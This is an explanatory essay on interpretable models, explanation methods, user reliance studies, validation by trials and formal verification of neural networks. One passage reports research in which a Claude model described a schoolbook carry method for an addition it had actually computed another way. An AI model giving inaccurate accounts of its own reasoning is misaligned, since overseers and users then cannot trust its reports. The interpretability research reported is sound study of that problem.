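Interpretable models can predict as well as black boxes, despite the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. Besides the three-rule list that matches COMPAS, Rudin cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted the defaults just as well. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent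 on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff get 1 per cent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in the roughly 130 entries COMPAS requires is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

Rudin argues that accurate simple models might be common because of what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. If many different models do well on the data, at least one of them is probably simple. This abundance of equally good models also makes rankings of features unstable. The argument is a conjecture, and it doesn't provide a way to find the simple model. The search can be computationally hard, although the program that produced the three-rule list took less than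 a minute on its data.

Rudin makes her strongest claim about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Even there, the evidence has become less favourable. Tabular foundation models are now available. These are large neural networks trained in advance to make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and were among the strongest methods when Rudin wrote. If simple models only match boosted trees, choosing a simple model may now mean losing some accuracy. But *TabTune* presents its authors' own software, and it says boosted trees may still be preferable for large, well-labelled problems in a single field.

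Some researchers are trying to make the new models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which uses a foundation model to draw a curve for each feature, like those of the pneumonia model. It also describes a model that predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes in past cases, so a user could see which cases counted most.

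Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin's colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. For example, it might match a bird's head to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow in a training picture. The final answer is a weighted sum of these resemblances, so they are part of the calculation, and the network is about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. But it measures resemblance with layers that nobody can interpret. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched their colour, their shape or the leaves behind them.

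The recommendation is of little use for language models so far, because nobody has built a model that can write a program or a proof and is also simple enough for a person to follow its calculations.

### Reading the computation inside a network

Another approach is to study the calculation inside the unreadable model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as trying to identify how a model's components work together to carry out algorithms. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, but researchers in this field record the numbers inside the network as it runs. They look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas and trace how one pattern affects another. Then they suppress or strengthen a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted.

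In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this approach to study how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together these give the answer, because 95 is the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method correctly gives 95, but the model hadn't used it. In the hint tests for chains of thought, researchers can only infer such a mismatch from changes in the answer. Here, the researchers could compare the model's explanation with the computation they had traced inside the network.

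The faithfulness problem remains. To make the network readable, the researchers replaced parts of it with a stand-in built from more recognisable components. The stand-in didn't reproduce everything the original computed, though suppressing components in the real model helped confirm that the two worked alike. The researchers also said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Adding two small numbers is also a far shorter task than writing a proof or a long program.

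A partial explanation of a model is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If researchers find a component that detects rulers, and removing it changes the diagnosis, they have shown that the model uses rulers, even if they understand nothing else about it. To show that it uses only the lesion, they would have to account for everything that affects the output.

### Is explaining black boxes a mistake?

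Afroogh and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers from universities and companies, argue that the field needs to change direction. They criticise post-hoc explanations that aim to win users' trust, but do not object to interpretable models or to engineers using the same tools for debugging. Their central argument, which resembles Rudin's, is that if an explanation is completely faithful, the model was never really a black box, and otherwise the explanation is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. They would prefer experts to certify systems by checking their outputs, and would keep the study of a model's internals as a technical field, without claiming that it explains the world.

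The argument is less decisive than it looks, because an explanation can answer one question faithfully without describing the whole model. For example, the gradient can be used to determine reliably whether a tiny change in one input would affect the output, even if the network has millions of parameters and nobody can follow its computation. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which leads to a similar reply.

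People can also find out whether an explanation is faithful in the respect that matters to them. Researchers tested the horse classifier with and without the photographer's tag, so they no longer had to take the heat maps on trust. Anyone with the training data could also check LIME's explanation involving the word "Posting".

The criticism is much stronger for users, who can seldom run such experiments. The law students had no way to tell that the rules they were shown were not the model's own. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems that generate explanations, which found that most gave only shallow ones. Users gained the most understanding from systems they could interact with, but few systems allowed this.

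Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six more law students. These students could explore different explanations of the bail model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but their judgement was close to that of the students who had seen the real rules. They also had an advantage a defendant wouldn't have, because the people answering their questions wanted them to find the bias.

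## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations raise trust a little on average, but someone who trusts a system more isn't necessarily better at noticing its mistakes. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, users accept 70 per cent of its right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, or 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of each, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. They trust the system more, but 80 per cent of the answers they accept are right either way, the same share as if they had accepted answers at random.

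The users may still do better overall with explanations. Suppose that in the remaining cases they use their own judgement, which is right 60 per cent of the time. They then get 56 + 18 = 74 cases right without explanations and 72 + 6 = 78 with them. They gain because they defer more often to a system that is more accurate than they are, but the totals alone could make it look as if the explanations had helped them judge its answers. Deferring every time would have given them 80. If their own judgement were right 90 per cent of the time, the same explanations would have lowered their total from 83 to 81.

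To find out whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, we need to compare two rates:

gap = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

In this example, the gap is zero with or without explanations.

### Explanations that make people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations had mostly used systems that were much better than their users. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people with the model's help were right 75 per cent of the time, much more often than people alone but less often than the model alone. People could improve a lot in such a study just by agreeing with the model more often.

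Bansal and colleagues chose cases where the system was about as accurate as an average person. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for an answer to the logic question.

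People working with the system did better than either did alone, whether or not they saw explanations. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing the system's confidence figure. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right, so the gains on right answers and the losses on wrong ones roughly cancelled out. For example, one beer review begins with praise and ends with criticism, and a reader who sees the first sentence highlighted may not read to the end. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both verdicts made people less inclined to accept the system's answer regardless, but it didn't make them more accurate.

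*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found a larger effect among 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone. They could then change their answer after seeing advice from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got only the advice. Four other groups could also explore explanations from five methods, including SHAP, on a dashboard or through one of three chatbots.

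| | Advice only | Advice with explanations (range of four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system in the end | 74% | 85–89% |
| Switched to its answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57–58% |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 11–29% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 63–67% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The 11 per cent figure comes from the group whose chatbot used a language model, which let participants ask questions in their own words. That group also spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes, compared with 22 for the group without explanations. He and colleagues suspect that exploring the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. The system was wrong about only three of the ten applications, so each person's score for resisting bad advice is rough, but the difference between the groups is large.

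In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the logic questions from Bansal's experiment and found that making people trust the system less would have achieved little. They distinguish between the loss from following a system too often or too rarely and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions.

Suppose a woman and a system disagree on 20 questions. The system is right on 12 and she is right on the other 8. She follows the system on 12 questions, which is the ideal number, but it is right on only 8 of those. She is right on 4 of the 8 questions where she keeps her own answer. She gets 12 right in total, the same as if she had always followed the system.

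Participants in Bansal's experiment followed the system somewhat more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal is demanding because it assumes someone who makes the best possible use of the available information on every question. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate of that ideal.

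### Explanations that expose a fault

Explanations have worked better when they showed something people could recognise as wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier, which called an animal a wolf if the picture contained snow and a husky if it didn't. They showed graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were right, but it had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, then saw LIME's explanations and answered again. Their trust dropped substantially.

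The sample was small, and all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so they probably knew that classifiers can pick up on backgrounds. They also answered the same question twice, and some may have worked out the problem on a second look. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another test with wolves and huskies, in which a control group saw a map that highlighted parts of the picture but had nothing to do with the model. This was done in case people try harder whenever they get an explanation. All the real explanation methods helped people more than this map did.

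The students in Ribeiro's study had to judge a classifier as a whole rather than its individual answers, but what they learned would help with individual answers too. Someone who knows that the classifier relies on snow can doubt the answer "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help experts judge single answers. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a reference picture of a faultless product and a quality score from an AI system. The workers were split into two groups, and the only difference was that one group also saw a heat map showing where the defect might be.

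Workers who saw heat maps scored 96.3 per cent on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products they rejected and the share of faultless ones they approved. Workers without heat maps scored 88.6 per cent. The system alone scored 95.6 per cent, so workers without heat maps would have done better by following it. Both groups took about five seconds per picture.

In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, a smaller gain than in the first experiment. The rates at which the radiologists followed the system show that this gain was mostly of a different kind.

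| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Workers, score and heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, score and heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

The factory workers accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The radiologists accepted more of both, and the gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones hardly changed. Their accuracy rose mainly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right, as in the invented example. Heat maps didn't help them find more lesions. Both groups of radiologists found 90.4 per cent, and the improvement came from fewer false alarms.

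### Who can check, and at what cost

The results probably differed because the factory workers could check what the heat map showed. If it highlighted a spot on a circuit board, they could compare that spot with the reference picture and see whether a part was missing. A radiologist looking at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion, which is the question she started with. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in the people, the pictures and the quality of the system.

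General expertise may matter less than whether a person can judge the particular thing an explanation shows. Radiologists know far more about lungs than most people know about wolves, but anyone can see that snow isn't part of a wolf. A heat map could also have helped the factory workers by pointing to the defect, even if it didn't faithfully describe the system's calculation.

People who can check an answer don't always do so. Bansal's participants could check answers about beer reviews by reading the reviews, but they often accepted wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

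Suppose a right answer earns a user 50 cents and the system is wrong one time in five. If checking catches every mistake, it is worth 10 cents per case on average. A user who would pay 20 cents to avoid checking is better off accepting every answer unchecked. If an explanation makes checking so easy that she would pay only 5 cents to avoid it, she should check every time. An explanation that takes as long to follow as doing the task won't change what she does.

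Vasconcelos tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI system. Mazes suit this test because anyone can check a proposed route by tracing it, but doing so takes some time in a large maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment for success all affected how often people accepted wrong answers, and in some conditions explanations reduced overreliance. This account could also explain why the loan explanations failed, since they took a long time to explore and could not show a participant whether an applicant would repay.

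If people rely too much on AI advice because checking it isn't worth the effort, they should do better when more is at stake. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite in a small experiment without explanations. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease in cartoon-like creatures, with advice from a system that was right in 28 of 40 cases. Some read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while others read that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50, but only if they were more accurate.

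People in the second group took longer over each case, but they were no more accurate and followed more of the wrong advice. Johnson suggests that the creatures were so complex that participants couldn't verify their own judgement and deferred to the system under pressure. Extra effort leads to the right answer in a maze, but it may only make people more anxious about disagreeing when they have no good way to check. The difference in overreliance was modest, though, and there were few participants, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

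### Making people decide first

An explanation that contains a clue to a mistake may not help if people overlook the clue. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either only its prediction or also how it weighted the features. All participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

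The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who were shown the model's workings could have seen why, since the number of bathrooms was one of the features it used. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, they corrected the mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information overwhelmed them.

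Two later experiments support this. In one, participants estimated the price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the other, a line of text told some participants that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Someone who starts with the model's formula may check only whether the arithmetic makes sense, while someone who has already estimated the apartment's price is more likely to notice when the model's price is absurd.

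*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people rely on AI advice. Designs that make people think before they accept an answer, known as cognitive forcing, were among the few methods that helped. Offering a second opinion also helped. Highlighting the features that influenced the system's answer made no difference, and neither did showing similar examples or the system's uncertainty.

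But deciding first is not enough. All of He and colleagues' participants decided before they saw the advice, and those with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the system disagreed. One of the chatbots reminded people which features they had considered important and encouraged them to compare these with the explanation, but its users kept 26 per cent of their right answers when the system was wrong, about the same as the other groups with explanations. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review also had people decide first, so that researchers could measure what the advice changed, and the results of those studies were still mixed.

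A user who has her own answer can notice when she disagrees with the system. She then needs a way to find out which answer is right, but the loan explanations included only reasons for the system's answer.

### Telling people what a system can't do

Developers could also tell people about a system's weaknesses. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain and a classifier that tells melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The classifier had an AUC of 0.9548 on held-out pictures, which means it would score a random melanoma above a random mole about 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of its diagnoses were right.

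Every participant looked at 15 lesions. For each one, they saw the classifier's melanoma score, a second score for how closely the picture resembled the training data, and a saliency map. Everyone got these same explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations are better than none. It varied what people learned beforehand, in one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the classifier was confident
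- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each
- one example of each, and a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture slightly could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same

After each lesion, participants rated the prediction from 0 to 100 on how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues calculated calibration as the distance between these ratings and six measures of the classifier's real performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 lesions that participant had seen.

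Only the introduction that disclosed the classifier's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only in the ratings of single cases. A longer questionnaire about trust in the whole system showed no effect after the researchers controlled for how trusting people were to begin with. In the single-case ratings, people who learned about the limitations differed from those who saw no examples on only three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. They did not differ reliably from people who saw the same kinds of examples without the demonstration, so it is hard to say how much the demonstration itself contributed.

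People who learned about the limitations trusted the predictions more, with ratings about six points higher than those of people who saw no examples. They may have taken the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Similarly, people in the experiment on prison sentences were suspicious when someone withheld information.

This makes it doubtful that the disclosure helped anyone spot mistakes. The researchers compared each person's ratings across all 15 cases with the classifier's overall performance. If a classifier is right 70 per cent of the time, someone who rates every prediction 70 is perfectly calibrated by this standard, even though she can't tell the right predictions from the wrong ones. Raising everyone's ratings by six points could bring them closer to the classifier's performance without making anyone better at judging individual lesions.

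Ventura and colleagues found no improvement in calibration with experience either. Participants had little to learn from, since they saw only fifteen cases and didn't know the right diagnoses. The researchers also couldn't reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case, so they couldn't rule out an improvement.

The set of 15 lesions a person saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, compared with about 3 per cent for the introduction. Part of this difference arose because the classifier did better on some sets than on others, so the same rating could be close to its real performance on one set and far from it on another. For the ratings themselves, the set of lesions accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation and the introduction for about 5 per cent.

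### Counting overreliance

These results are hard to combine because the researchers measured different things. Ventura and colleagues asked for ratings, He and colleagues counted changed answers, and Senoner and colleagues counted errors. Ratings may not distinguish the concepts that researchers care about. In the lesion study, the correlations among the three ratings were between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants apparently saw little difference between trusting a prediction and thinking it accurate. Raees and Papangelis add that high reported trust doesn't show that people rely on a system when they should.

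Studies that observe behaviour can still define overreliance differently. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies used the traditional definition, which counts every case where the system and the person's final answer are both wrong. Ten used a newer definition that excludes cases where the person was already wrong before seeing the advice.

Suppose a system wrongly calls 20 malignant lesions harmless. A doctor had already made the same mistake about 10 of them, and she keeps those answers. She was right about the other 10 but switches to the system's answer on 5. By the traditional definition, she overrelied in 15 of 20 cases, or 75 per cent. By the newer one, she did so in 5 of 10, or 50 per cent. Even if she had never seen the system's answers, her rate by the traditional definition would have been 50 per cent, because she was already wrong about 10 of the 20.

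The newer definition comes closer to measuring the advice's effect, but it requires people to answer before seeing the advice, which may change how they treat it. A doctor who sees the system's answer as soon as she opens a patient's file may rely on it more than participants did in any of these experiments.

In addition, 20 of the 22 studies used participants with no special knowledge of the task, and seven used a simulated AI system. Lay participants may have little reason to care about the loan or lesion they are assessing, and they often can't judge what an explanation shows them. Senoner and colleagues avoided both problems by testing experts on realistic tasks.

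## Can trust be justified without an explanation?

People trust many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. If trials are enough to justify trust in a drug, they may be enough for an AI system too.

As Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, the philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that where medicine lacks a theory of why things work, doctors shouldn't give up accuracy to get an explanation, because patients would then face more missed diseases and unnecessary tests. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease, and an unreadable model finds 92 per cent of them while a readable one finds 90 per cent. Choosing the readable model means missing 200 more patients, so it must have some other benefit large enough to outweigh that harm.

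A plausible explanation can also mislead doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that women who had less drastic operations lived just as long.

In the asthma case, defenders of testing argue that the pneumonia model was right about patients who received the usual care, and that the danger was in using it to decide who could go without that care. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and a similar rule for AI would have kept the hospital from using the model for a decision it hadn't been validated for. But someone would have had to notice that these were different tasks, which requires knowing how the hospital produced its records.

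In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues similarly argued that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. They considered rigorous validation in different populations a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a philosophical basis for trusting a system without an explanation, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor can believe the chemotherapy dose a system calculates without knowing how the system calculated it, if she has evidence that the system is reliable. The evidence can come from comparing its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that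 they don't depend on some arbitrary feature of the model, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

Reliability requires more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a test, but experts know that the shape of a face isn't a reliable sign of criminality, so the system would not count as reliable.

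Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can justify trust. If a second program explains the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. This is a good objection to a heat map that a user has to take on trust. It is weaker against an interpretable model, which needs no second program, and against explanations that somebody has checked by experiment.

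The theory doesn't settle how reliable a system has to be. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, says occasional errors and even low predictive accuracy are tolerable if the algorithm keeps producing outputs of scientific value. A hospital would want a stricter standard for chemotherapy. The role of explanation is also unclear. Durán and Jongsma say their theory doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, a tension that Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

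Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief doesn't by itself justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could say they put safety first, and knowing that the prediction is accurate isn't enough to determine which group is right.

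### Is running the model enough?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run the model at will is both. Shen starts from the idea of trust as a contract and defines a model's trustworthiness as a probability:

P(S = 1 | B)

S = 1 means the model meets the contract, and B is all the evidence about its behaviour. An explanation matters only as one possible source of that evidence. Someone who can run the model on any data can measure its behaviour directly, so she doesn't need to see inside it.

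Reading a complex model isn't enough to justify trusting it. Shen compares this to reading a long program, which engineers would not trust until they had run it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it.

The claim that running the model is sufficient is close to true by definition, but it leaves out the hardest part of testing. To mark a classifier's answers on new photographs, a tester needs the correct diagnoses, which running the classifier doesn't supply. She also has to know what to look for. Shen accepts that testing can take enormous effort in practice, and that an explanation can reveal a weakness with little or no data. For example, researchers found that an image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoon, from which one can predict that it will do badly on pictures of sauce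 without spoons.

Shen adds that insights of this kind are much better at lowering trust than raising it.

Most people affected by an AI system can't run it at will, so a patient has to trust the hospital that tested the system, and a loan applicant has to trust the bank. Shen treats this as a separate problem that combines trust in the system with trust in the people who use it.

### Are people any easier to explain?

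Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold AI systems to a stricter standard than people. People often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards and sincerely believe them. A loan officer may turn down an applicant because of a bad first impression and then cite the applicant's income, and nobody asks the officer to explain what happened in his brain.

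Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. People usually explain even an important decision by naming the factor that mattered most and defending it in a few sentences, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should take a similar form. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

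If people often invent the reasons they give, though, we also have grounds to trust those reasons less. We usually require doctors to pass examinations, work under supervision and accept second opinions, rather than trusting them on their stated reasons alone. The comparison therefore supports checking machines at least as thoroughly as people, but it doesn't show that a machine is trustworthy because its reasons are no worse than ours.

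Hill grants in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are as opaque as machines, but argues that human mistakes are fairly predictable because our minds evolved slowly and resemble one another. AI systems are trained on different data for different goals, and they change quickly. Buijsman mentions a Tesla that slowed down on a motorway because its software took the full moon for an orange traffic light, a mistake few drivers would make even when tired or careless. Hill also worries that AI systems may discriminate in new ways that are harder to notice. Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency.

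Hill accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as they are. A long record with a stable system would therefore resolve much of this objection, so the debate depends on how good the available records are.

### A trial of breast screening

Some of the best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram first, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores.

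Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, often because screening missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

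This is the kind of evidence London calls for. A health service could reasonably adopt the system because of it, although nobody can follow the network's calculation. But the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show whether they would have done as well without being shown what the system had detected. The trial was also too short to show whether the extra cancers would have become dangerous. Véliz and colleagues point out that overtreatment is hard to recognise in individual patients, since a woman who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a successful case.

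### Driverless taxis

In a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo has an interest in the result, its researchers had to choose which human crashes to compare with, and the serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. But American companies have to report crashes involving their self-driving cars to the government, so outsiders can check at least part of the comparison. The differences are also large enough that moderate errors in the human estimates wouldn't reverse them.

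The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, we would expect them to cause only about 0.6 in 56.7 million, so even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo also changed its software along the way, so the record covers several versions. It is good evidence that the company has been able to keep its cars safe in those cities, but weaker evidence about the safety of the next version or of driving in a city with heavy snow.

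### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can prove how some neural networks behave without testing or explaining them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did this for 45 small networks that give steering advice to unmanned aircraft in danger of a collision. The networks were an experimental replacement for a large table of instructions.

The method works because each unit in such a network passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise gives zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network becomes a linear formula. For example, a network might add the outputs of two units, one receiving x and the other −x. To prove that its output never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, we need to check only two cases. The output is x when x is positive or zero, and −x when x is negative. Neither can exceed 1 in that range, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs,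 which no test could try one by one.

Each of the aircraft networks had 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues wrote a program that splits a problem into cases only when it has to. They used it to check requirements such as how the network should rate the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is distant and much slower. The program proved that some of the requirements were met and found inputs that violated others.

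These proofs complicate Shen's claim because they establish how a network behaves without anyone running it. They require access to every number inside the network, but nobody has to understand what the numbers mean.

Faster tools followed, and researchers now compare them in regular competitions. But the early proofs covered single pieces of advice, while a pilot cares about the whole encounter. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined sequences of advice from these networks and found encounters that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder that flew straight.

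As with a Lean proof, the guarantee covers only the statement somebody wrote down. That is a serious limit for a car that has to recognise pedestrians, because nobody can write a formula for all the pictures that contain a pedestrian.

### What a record doesn't cover

A system's track record is evidence about the places and people it came from. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the New York hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Conditions in one place can also change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect serious cancers in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the algorithm may keep sending people from that postcode for surgery they don't need. An explanation that mentioned the postcode would give doctors a reason to check whether the factory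 was still open.

The system itself can change too. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A developer can carry part of the old record over to a new version by running both on the same cases. If they disagree on a fraction d of cases, then

|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ d

If the old version of a system was wrong on 1 per cent of cases and the new version disagrees with it on 0.2 per cent of new cases, the new version is wrong on at most 1.2 per cent. The developer can work this out without an explanation or the right answers to the new cases, but those cases have to resemble the ones the system will be used on. A major update that changes 10 per cent of the answers would need a new trial.

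Rare harms may not show up even in a large trial. About 53,000 women in the MASAI trial had AI-supported screening. If the system caused some serious harm to one woman in 100,000, the chance that none of the 53,000 suffered it would be about 59 per cent.

Average results can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose doctors find 80 per cent of cancers in every group of patients. A new system finds only 40 per cent in a group that makes up a twentieth of the cases, but 90 per cent in everyone else. Overall it finds 87.5 per cent, so the trial counts as a success. Buijsman describes an argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan that testers can detect such biases from the outcomes, without an explanation. They can if they compare the right groups and have enough cases in each. An explanation may help when nobody has thought of the group beforehand.

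### When an accurate system leads to worse decisions

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should want more than an accurate system, because a person usually makes the final decision in high-stakes settings. In one study that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without help, mainly because they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time when the system disagreed with them. In another study, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

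These results undermine trust based on the system's own accuracy, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Explanations often make people accept wrong answers as well as right ones, and Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods don't provide what people need to rely on AI well. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the person and the system together. MASAI did this, so its results include any cases where a radiologist wrongly overruled the software or wrongly deferred to it.

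### Reasons that a person is owed

Suppose a bank shows that its model wrongly refuses only 1 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. That error rate might justify trusting the model overall. A woman it has refused may accept this and still want to know why it refused her, for reasons other than deciding whether to trust it. She may be in the 1 per cent, and without an explanation she can't show that the bank used the wrong figure for her income or find out what to change.

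Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, concludes that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. We require people to explain only some of their decisions. An AI system used for harmless purposes therefore needs no explanation, but a loan refusal does, so Robbins would not let opaque machine learning make that decision.

Robbins goes further and argues that explainable machine learning is pointless for such decisions. On this argument, we can judge an explanation only if we know which considerations are acceptable, and if we know that, we can write them into an ordinary program. But we can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight to give each one. A bank may decide that income, debts and missed payments are acceptable grounds and still need data to learn how strongly each one predicts default.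 An interpretable model can learn those weights while using only the factors the bank has accepted.

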